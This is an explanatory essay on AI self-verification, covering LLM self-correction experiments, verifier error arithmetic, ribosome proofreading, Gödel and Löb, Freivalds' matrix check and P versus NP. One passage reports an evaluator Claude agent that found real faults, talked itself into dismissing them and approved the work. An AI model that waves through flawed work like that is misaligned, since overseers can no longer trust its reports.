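# Can a system verify itself? AI self-correction and the cost of biological proofreading

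## What does it mean for a system to verify itself?

A system verifies itself when it checks its own output for errors and acts on the result, with nobody outside telling it whether the output was right. Most current work concerns large language models, programs trained on text that answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer. These models make mistakes and produce far more than people can read, so an obvious remedy is to ask the model to check its own work. Living cells have a similar problem when they copy genes and translate them into proteins, and they too check their work more than once. In both cases, another check helps little if it misses the same errors as the step before it.

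A system that verifies itself has two roles. The generator produces a candidate answer, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. One model can fill both roles by writing a solution and then being prompted to judge it. External feedback is information about correctness that comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a search result or a human label. Researchers call a model's revision of its own answer without such feedback intrinsic self-correction, a term that goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They needed the term because some earlier systems had used the known right answer to decide when the model should stop revising. The reported gains vanished when Huang and colleagues removed that signal, so those gains did not show that the models could verify their own answers.

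### Where the information comes from

These definitions leave some cases hard to classify. We can sort them by asking what information the verifier has that the generator lacked.

When a model rereads its answer in the same conversation, the answer is the only new input. Rereading can still help, because checking an answer may take less work than finding one. The standard example is a Boolean formula, a list of true-or-false conditions that must all hold together. Finding values that satisfy every condition can take a long search, while checking proposed values takes a single pass. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave such formulas to five models and asked each to revisit its answer. All five improved, and Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct.

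Message labels make rereading harder to classify. A chat model receives its conversation as a series of messages, each marked with a role such as user, assistant or tool. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took wrong intermediate claims from a model's reasoning and presented exact copies of them as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the rate at which the model openly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points under the most effective label. This still counts as intrinsic self-correction, even though the claims were labeled as coming from elsewhere, because no information about their correctness had been added. The experiment measured open rejection rather than final accuracy because models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step.

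The errors in that experiment were planted. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, no matter whose errors they were said to be.

A model that reviews its work in a fresh session no longer sees the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, gave the reviewing session only the finished text or code and a checklist, on the theory that earlier instructions and reasoning anchor a model to its first judgment. The test used 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session. Its lead over a single review in the old session was small and not significant,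 and the lack of significance depended on leaving out one run whose records Song could not confirm. A fresh session still uses the same trained model, so it keeps any gaps left by training.

A second model brings something from outside the first because it was trained differently, so Huang and colleagues count other models as external feedback. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, treat correction across models as a separate category, unsuited to showing whether a model can improve its own answers. Both usages are reasonable, and the choice depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two models that check each other with no further information are together a system verifying itself. Using a different model also doesn't guarantee an independent check. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes independence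 of context, time, role and model, and warns that a reviewer from another developer may still have overlapping training data and correlated errors.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, checks code without relying on a model's judgment, and so does a suite of tests. These checks are limited, since code that compiles may compute the wrong thing and tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down, but they can still be very useful. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs by AI agents. In software engineering, the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, which the researchers attribute to failing tests and error messages. Agents operating a computer terminal usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19%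 of tasks. The two kinds of task differ in more than their feedback, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Lean, a proof checker, lies at the far end of the scale. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. For practical purposes, Lean accepts no invalid proofs. But it cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so if a model translated the theorem, that part of the check still depends on the model. The same is true of tests that a model writes for its own code.

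Many working systems mix these cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one in an engineering article on building whole applications without human help. One Claude agent wrote the software, and a second clicked through the running program looking for faults. The program supplied external information, but a Claude model had to interpret it. In early runs, the second agent found real faults, then reasoned that it could dismiss them and approved the work.

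### Detecting, locating, repairing

"Catching an error" covers three separate abilities: detecting that something in an answer is wrong, locating the step where it went wrong, and repairing it by producing a correct answer. A model that succeeds at one may still fail at another.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best model they tested, named the right step, or correctly reported that there was none, 53% of the time. They then told another model, PaLM 2, where its first mistake was and had it redo the solution from that point. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared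 with 20% when PaLM 2 restarted from a random point.

Those models are long out of date, but locating a mistake is still hard. Rahman and colleagues asked six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in long agent runs. The best scores were 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on terminal runs. The models had to name the exact step, which is a strict standard, and human annotators did not always agree on the step either. The models were better at judging only whether a run had failed, though each tended either to flag good runs or to pass bad ones.

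Any scoring of verifiers has to account for this difference. *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on grading mathematical proofs, uses two measures. "Binary accuracy" gives credit for calling an invalid proof invalid, while "exact accuracy" also requires identifying the first bad step. A judge that rejects a bad proof because of an imagined flaw in a sound step gets credit for binary accuracy but not for exact accuracy, and anyone who used its advice to fix the proof would change the wrong line.

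A model can correct a wrong answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the fault, so the three abilities need not come in order. Ryo Kamoi, in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, describes detection as the precondition of correction and its bottleneck. But Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model, recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, yet fixed 43 of them when asked to verify and correct its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but fixed only 45.

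GPT-3.5's repairs fell from 45 to 26 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 43 to 19 when the models first had to guess where the error was. This is consistent with the results of Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location, because a model that has to guess may try to repair the wrong place.

Li measured detection only on wrong solutions. A model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%, and a tendency to do this may partly explain GPT-3.5's high score. Evaluating a verifier also requires measuring how often it rejects correct solutions.

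### The arithmetic of one check

A verifier's true-accept rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Either rate alone can be misleading. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of steps in difficult mathematical solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, so its true-accept rate was high whichever model had written the solution, but it was of little use for finding stronger models' errors.

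Suppose that a generator is right 80% of the time, and that its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and 72 of those get through, while 20 are wrong and 6 of those get through. The verifier has accepted 78 answers, of which 6 are wrong. Error has fallen from 20% to 7.7%. In general:

*odds of error among accepted answers = odds of error before the check × (false-accept rate ÷ true-accept rate)*

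In the example, the odds of a wrong answer before the check are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The fraction is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. Their product is 0.083, or one wrong answer for every twelve right ones, which is the same 7.7%. The inverse of the fraction is the verifier's discrimination factor, which is how many times more likely a right answer is to pass than a wrong one. Here it is three.

The gain requires extra attempts, an average of 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.28, for each accepted answer if the system tries again after every rejection. The verifier also rejected 22 answers, of which 8, more than a third, were right.

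Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same reasoning to compare verifiers. They subtract the generator's raw accuracy from the accuracy among accepted answers. In the example, 92.3% minus 80% gives a gain of 12.3 percentage points. This gain is often called the generation-verification gap. To test how well the calculation predicts real gains, they ran 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gain tracked the observed one, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

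For a given starting error rate, the discrimination factor determines the accuracy a check can reach, while the acceptance rates themselves determine how many attempts it takes. A stricter verifier that accepted 45% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones would also leave 7.7% error, but it would take 2.56 attempts on average.

The generator's initial accuracy matters just as much. On hard questions, where the generator is right only 20% of the time, 57% of the answers the original verifier accepted would be wrong. With a generator that is right 99% of the time, the verifier would reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.3% among accepted answers, but 93% of the answers it rejected would be right. Anthropic found something similar in practice. As its models improved, the separate evaluator became overhead on tasks the generator already handled well, but remained useful for tasks at the edge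 of the generator's ability. Repair also depends on initial accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that their procedure on the shuffled-objects puzzles would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower the accuracy of a model that started at 99% to 92.8%.

All of this assumes that each new attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, but real generators tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. In the extreme case, the generator always answers four fifths of the questions correctly and always fails on the rest. If the system retries until the verifier accepts, it repeats the failed questions until the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The final error rate is still 20%, after an average of 1.56 attempts per question. A verifier helps such a generator only if the system may leave a question unanswered.

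Suppose a second check has the same two rates and is independent, meaning that its chances of missing an error and of rejecting a right answer do not depend on the first check's verdict. The odds of error then shrink by another factor of three, to 0.028, which is an error rate of 2.7%, at 1.5 attempts per accepted answer. If the second check merely repeats the first verdict, error stays at 7.7%, even though the system reads every accepted answer once more. Most real second checks fall somewhere between these two results, because verifiers can share errors with each other and with the generator.

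### Why small error rates matter

Whether 2.7% is good enough depends on how many steps have to go right. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a product of 300 steps to be flawless half the time, each step must fail less than about 0.23% of the time. With an error rate of 1% per step, only about one product in twenty would be flawless. The table applies the example verifier to every step in the chain, on the generous assumption that all checks and retries are independent.

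| Independent checks per step | Error left per step | Attempts per accepted step | Chance that 300 steps are flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 | practically zero |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.28 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.50 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.92% | 1.70 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 1.90 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 2.11 | 73% |

Errors in real chains tend to cluster. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Every step in a flawless run follows a right one, so only the lower rate determines how often such runs occur. At 3.0%, a run of 28 steps, the average length for those tasks, would be flawless about 43% of the time. Using the overall error rate, roughly 4.8% if both figures held throughout, would give 25%. The overall rate overstates the chance of a first mistake and understates how many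 more tend to follow.

Cells face the 300-step problem whenever they build a protein 300 amino acids long. The ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, adds amino acids one at a time in the order encoded by a genetic message, and each arrives on a carrier molecule. *Many will enter, few will win* (Koslover, Lin and Phillips, 2025) estimates that if the ribosome relied only on correct carriers binding more tightly than wrong ones, it would err more than 5% of the time. At a 5% error rate, about one chain in five million would be flawless. The cell does far better because the ribosome tests each carrier again after it binds. It uses fuel to move the carrier into a second state, from which wrong carriers are again more likely to drop off than correct ones. Biologists call this kinetic proofreading. The paper compares it to a club with a sign on its swinging outer door and an identity check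 at the inner one. The second test uses fuel even on carriers that then drop off, including some correct ones, which have to start over.

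## What has been proved about programs and theories that check themselves?

Long before language models, logicians and computer scientists asked whether mathematical theories and programs could check themselves, and they proved partial answers. The best-known theorems show that a theory cannot be used to prove its own reliability, but they rule out less than people often suppose. Researchers later found ways for programs to check and even correct their own answers, and users can make the chance of error as small as they like by running more computation.

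### Consistency proofs from the inside

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and its theorems are the sentences that follow from the axioms by the rules. The theory is consistent if no sentence and its negation are both theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a theory of arithmetic can also express facts about its own proofs. One such fact is that the theory is consistent. His second incompleteness theorem concerns that sentence:

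*If a theory is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and includes a modest amount of arithmetic, then it does not prove its own consistency.*

A theory's proof of its own consistency would not show that the theory is consistent. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory can also prove that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, among theories that meet his other two conditions, the ones that prove their own consistency are exactly the inconsistent ones. A verifier that accepted these theories whenever they proved their own consistency would therefore have a false-accept rate of 100% and a true-accept rate of zero.

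Martin Löb extended the result in 1955. To trust a theory about some sentence P is to believe that if the theory proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that a theory with enough arithmetic can prove this about P only where it already proves P:

*If a theory proves "if this theory proves P, then P", then it proves P.*

His argument uses a sentence L that means "if this theory proves L, then P". Gödel's coding makes such self-reference legitimate. If the theory proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because confirming a given proof is simple arithmetic. From these two results it proves P, and by Löb's starting assumption P is then true. This shows that if the theory proves L, then P, which is exactly what L says. Every step can be carried out inside the theory, so the theory proves L. It therefore also proves that it proves L, and P follows.

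Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the statement that the theory does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this would also prove 0 = 1.

Both theorems concern guarantees that cover every case. A simple program can check whether a particular list of lines is a valid proof, because the check is finite. A consistent theory of arithmetic can even prove that none of its own proofs shorter than a million symbols ends in a contradiction, in principle by going through every candidate. It cannot prove this for proofs of every length at once.

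Proof checkers such as Lean check particular proofs, which Gödel's theorem does not rule out. The checkers could still contain bugs. Cook argues in *Automation and Validation* that this is a small worry, since a wrong proof written by an AI would get through only if its flaw happened to match an unknown bug in the checker. He thinks a far more likely problem is that people prove the wrong thing. His example is collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee held only if objects flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude.

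A second, separately written proof checker can further reduce the risk from bugs, because the two programs are unlikely to share the same one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding a Lean proof by OpenAI about how much computation matrix multiplication takes, then replaying it under two checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted it.

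### Checking a product without redoing it

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is found by multiplying the entries in a row of the first by the corresponding entries in a column of the second and adding the results. If both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, this schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) recounts that Rūsiņš Freivalds presented a way to check a proposed product in about *n*² steps in 1977.

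Suppose that a program returns C as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B. The test sets each entry of a column vector *r* to 0 or 1 by a coin flip. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. If C is right, the two always agree. The test takes less work than multiplying A by B because it needs only three products of a matrix and a vector, each taking *n*² multiplications.

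Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors.

| Vector *r* | B times *r* | A times that | C times *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
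| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so it affects the comparison only when the second coin comes up 1, which happens half the time. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof that any wrong product passes with probability at most one half. Subtract C from the true product, pick a nonzero entry in the difference, and fix every coin except the one that multiplies this entry. The row's totals for the two outcomes of that coin differ by the nonzero entry, so at most one of them can be zero, and the product passes only if the total is zero.

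Ten fresh vectors all miss the 51 with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. According to the University of Washington's *CSE525* lecture notes, the chance of error shrinks exponentially because the random bits are independent from trial to trial, while the running time grows only in proportion to the number of trials. Reusing one vector ten times also takes ten times as long, but it adds nothing. A vector that misses the error once, such as (1, 0), misses it every time, so the overall chance of a miss is still one half.

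The test accepts every right product, so ten fresh vectors give it a discrimination factor of at least 1,024. If a generator were right 80% of the time, the test would accept at most one wrong answer for every 4,096 right ones. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the ten rounds take 30 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. But in the two-by-two example, one round takes twelve multiplications, more than the eight needed to compute the product.

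The test also requires the vector to be independent of the error. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example of an error that a fixed check misses. An older scheme compares the row and column sums of C with their correct values. In the example, the right product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault swaps the two columns. Both columns add up to 12, so every sum is still right, and the scheme would miss the fault every time it ran. Freivalds' test catches it with half of all vectors. But if a generator knew the vector in advance, it could confine its errors to columns that the vector multiplies by zero, and the test would miss them.

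Choosing the entries of *r* from more numbers makes each round more likely to catch an error. If they ranged from 0 to 9, a round would miss the 51 only when the second entry was 0, which would happen a tenth of the time.

One might still prefer a check that never fails, but *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that a test that takes about *n*² steps without making random choices "remains elusive". Researchers had some reason for hope at the time, because many expected multiplication itself to take only about *n*² steps. By 2024 the best known method took about *n*^2.371, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more shocked by the lower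 bound, because he had expected proving it to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

Chen's main theorem is that a check that uses exact arithmetic, makes no random choices and must be right on every input has the same exponent as matrix multiplication. Such a check therefore takes about *n*^2.25 steps, and allowing a tiny, adjustable chance of error reduces that to *n*². For matrices with a million rows, the first number is about 32 times the second, ignoring constant factors.

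The bound applies to checks that must handle every possible error. Knowing something about the errors beforehand allows methods that need fewer resources. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* gives an algorithm that repairs a single wrong entry in about *n*² steps with no randomness. In the example, the rows of C should add up to 41 and 93 but add up to 41 and 94, and the columns should add up to 62 and 72 but add up to 62 and 73. The error must be in the second row and the second column, and the entry there is 1 too high. The sums are enough to detect, locate and repair the mistake, but only if C is guaranteed to have no more than one.

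### Checkers that must take another route

Freivalds' test is specific to matrices. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition of a checker in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker receives an input and a program meant to compute some function, and it may also run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept a program that is right on every input and reject one that is wrong on the given input. It may do either if the program is right on the given input but wrong on others. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe this as an application of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with modest computing power uses random questions to test a powerful but untrusted prover.

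One of Blum and Kannan's checkers can test a program's answer without knowing the right answer in advance. The program decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose it answers that networks G and H differ. The checker flips a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled copy and G. A correct program will answer that they match whenever the coin chose G and that they differ whenever it chose H. But if G and H were really the same, the shuffled copy would not reveal which one the coin chose, so the program's answer would agree with the coin only half the time. After ten rounds, the chance of missing the mistake would be 1 in 1,024. If the program instead answers that G and H match, the checker uses further runs to work out which point corresponds to which, then compares the connections one by one.

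Blum and Kannan also required that the checker's running time, excluding the time the program takes to answer, grow more slowly with the size of the input than the program's running time. This keeps checking fast. It also prevents a programmer from writing a second program for the same function, having it recompute the answer, and calling it a checker. The second program might easily contain the same bug as the first, especially if the same person wrote both. A checker that meets the requirement is too fast to repeat the program's steps, so it has to test the answer in another way. Freivalds' test, for example, uses *n*² steps to check a product that takes *n*^2.25 to compute.

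The rule guarantees a different computation, which is slightly weaker than an independent check, because a programmer who misreads the specification can build the same mistake into both programs. But most checking by language models doesn't have to meet even this requirement, since a model that rereads its answer can repeat the reasoning that produced it.

Silvio Micali extended the framework in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, using cryptography to give every computation a short certificate of correctness that a verifier can check without redoing the work. This could help someone who rents a computer check whether its owner ran the program. *Maverick* (2026) addresses that problem for language models and considers using Freivalds' test. The test saves no work when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, because checking the result takes about as many steps as computing it. When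 such methods work, they show that the machine did the model's arithmetic correctly, so a false answer from the model would still pass if the machine computed it faithfully.

### Repairing a program with its own answers

When a checker rejects an answer, the user is left without one. In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990), Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions the correct answer can still be recovered. Their simplest case is a linear function, one for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

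Take the function that multiplies a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keeps the last two digits, with all sums and differences wrapping around at 100. Suppose a program computes it correctly except on the inputs 40 to 49, where it always returns 0. For 42 the right answer is 94, since 7 × 42 = 294, but the program returns 0 however often one runs it. However, 42 is 17 + 25, and the program returns 19 for 17 and 75 for 25, which add up to 94.

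A user who does not know where the faults are can split the input at random. The user picks *r* from 0 to 99, runs the program on *r* and on 42 − *r*, and adds the results. Each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so each has a 10% chance of being one the program gets wrong, and the sum is wrong at most 20% of the time. If the user does this 21 times with fresh values of *r* and takes the majority answer, wrong sums form a majority about once in a thousand attempts.

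When queried directly, the program was always wrong about 42, so a vote among 21 direct queries would have returned 0 unanimously. After the random split, its chance of being right depends only on how often it errs across all inputs. A fresh *r* also makes each trial independent of the last, so voting works.

If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, a single trial is wrong at most 2ε of the time. A majority vote works only if each trial is right more than half the time, so this argument requires ε to be below one quarter. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld set the limit at one eighth, which keeps each trial right at least three quarters of the time and makes the vote reliable after few trials.

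A program can break this condition and still give consistent answers. Suppose it multiplies by 8 instead of 7. Its answers still add up as a linear function's should, so every random split gives the same result, and the vote is unanimous but wrong for most inputs. The correction procedure therefore comes with a test to run first. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that a program that passes the test can be corrected, and that the user can make the failure probability of both procedures as low as desired.

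The first part of the test checks on random inputs that *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) equals *P*(*x* + *y*), where *P* stands for the program's output. A program that nearly always passes this part must be close to some linear function, but it could be the wrong one. The second part therefore checks that raising the input by 1 raises the output by 7, which exposes the program that multiplies by 8. The 7 has to come from the specification, because comparing the program's answers with one another cannot supply it.

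### When finding is harder than checking

For matrix products, checking is faster than computing by a factor of about *n*^0.25. The gap looks far larger for other problems. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all possible groups.

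Computer scientists describe the gap between finding a solution and checking one with two classes of problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so their solutions are easy to check and hard to find, but nobody has proved this. If P equals NP, the advantage of checking over finding largely disappears. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a computer could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

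P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes the two classes differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. After the run of AI-written proofs in November, Aaronson wrote that he now felt "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far."

The known gap has shrunk for one central problem, 3-SAT. It concerns Boolean formulas in which each condition involves three variables, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Trying every assignment of true and false to *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) recounts that an algorithm from 1985 reduced this to about 1.618ⁿ, which is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A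 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm without human input, and the proof now exists in Lean.

3-SAT is therefore not exponentially hard, though no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The improvement also grows very slowly as formulas get larger. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal *n* at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every assignment. It would fall to half of *n* only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers already used in practice. Checking a proposed assignment still takes one pass through the formula.

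This advantage covers only some kinds of answer. A list of 300 names is enough to show that a group of mutual friends exists, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that none exists. Similarly, a reported bug is much easier to check than a claim that no bugs remain. The theory also assumes an exact test for what counts as a solution, and there is no such test for an essay or an informal argument. These theorems don't establish whether a language model judges such work better than it produces it, so researchers have had to find out by experiment.

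## Do language models fix their mistakes when asked to look again?

In the simplest experiment, researchers have a model answer a question, ask it to look again, and compare the two scores. They have run versions of this since 2023, and the results range from large gains to large losses, depending heavily on the task, the wording of the prompts, the baseline, and who decides when to stop revising.

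### The first gains and their critics

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, write feedback on it, and rewrite it using the feedback. The model repeated the last two steps up to four times. Each prompt included worked examples to show what specific, usable feedback looked like. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average.

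The gains varied widely by task. When GPT-4 had to write text that included up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45. Its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it rarely tried to fix anything. The gain on mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model its answer was wrong.

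Some of the largest gains were in preference rather than correctness. In the dialogue task, GPT-4's refined reply won 74.6% of comparisons and its first reply won 25.4%. The reported gain is 49.2 points, but a refined reply no better than the first would still have won half the time. Later work by Liangming Pan's group, described in Communications of the ACM, found that six models judged their own text too favourably, and more so with each round of refinement. Refinement often improved the wording without improving the content.

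Huang and colleagues chose three sets of questions on which earlier work had reported gains. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA is multiple-choice, and HotpotQA requires combining several facts. The models answered, reviewed their answers and answered again, for up to two rounds. As in the earlier work, Huang and colleagues used an answer key to stop the process once an answer was right. They also ran the test without the key.

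| Model and test | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

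With an answer key, a program can produce gains like these without any skill at correction. CommonSenseQA gives five options per question. If the program kept every right answer and replaced each wrong one with a random guess among the untried options, up to twice, it would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is most of the gain in the table.

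The losses without the key varied a lot. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K when the prompt asked it to verify and explain its answer. That is one of the 200 sampled questions, so the drop could easily be chance. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% under the default prompt, which asked it to report any serious problems.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the baselines in earlier work. In Self-Refine's writing task, the first prompt didn't clearly say that the text must include all the given concepts, but the feedback step checked for missing ones, so revision was making up for an omission in the instructions. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft and 75.1% after revising.

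Another baseline uses the same amount of computation to generate independent answers. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 used nine responses and raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues turned such objections into rules for a fair test. They argue that a test of whether a model can improve its own answers must start with the best answers the system can produce with the information it has. This rules out a system that searches the web only while revising, because it could have searched before answering. Running code and then repairing it is allowed, since the system cannot easily use the results before it has written any code.

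By this standard, they found no reliable evidence in work up to May 2024 that models can correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. They did find successes where the answer could be split into parts that are easier to check separately, where the system had reliable external feedback, or where it had large-scale training in correction.

### The break-even rule

Asking a model to look again gives it a chance to repair wrong answers and a chance to spoil right ones. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

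*change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd*

Revision raises accuracy only if *r* ÷ *d* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's initial accuracy, *r* is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and *d* is the fraction of right answers it makes wrong. If the model is right half the time, *r* only has to be greater than *d*. At 90% accuracy, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so *r* must be more than nine times *d*. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times *d*. If an answer key is used to keep right answers from being changed, *d* is zero and accuracy cannot fall.

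Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this rule to analyse 29 open-weight models. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It also lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from stated correlations.

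Two of the BoolQ results show why the repair rate alone can mislead. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, while Olmo-3.1-32B repaired only 20.7% but spoiled 1.4%. Because Llama started at 89% accuracy, its repair rate had to be about 8.4 times its spoiling rate to break even. The actual ratio was 6.4, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Olmo started at 86%, so it needed a ratio of only 6.1. Its actual ratio was 14.5, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

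The wording of the request affects how often models fix wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same first answers to BoolQ. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the most neutral one lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change caused more additional errors than additional corrections. Asking a model to find problems also implies that there may be some, which is an unreliable hint when most of its answers are right.

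Revising only the answers that need it could avoid the damage. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose those answers using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for another Qwen model on Corr2Cause, selective revision lost the entire 28-point gain that came from always revising. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The classifiers were also trained on examples marked right or wrong, so they added information that the model did not have.

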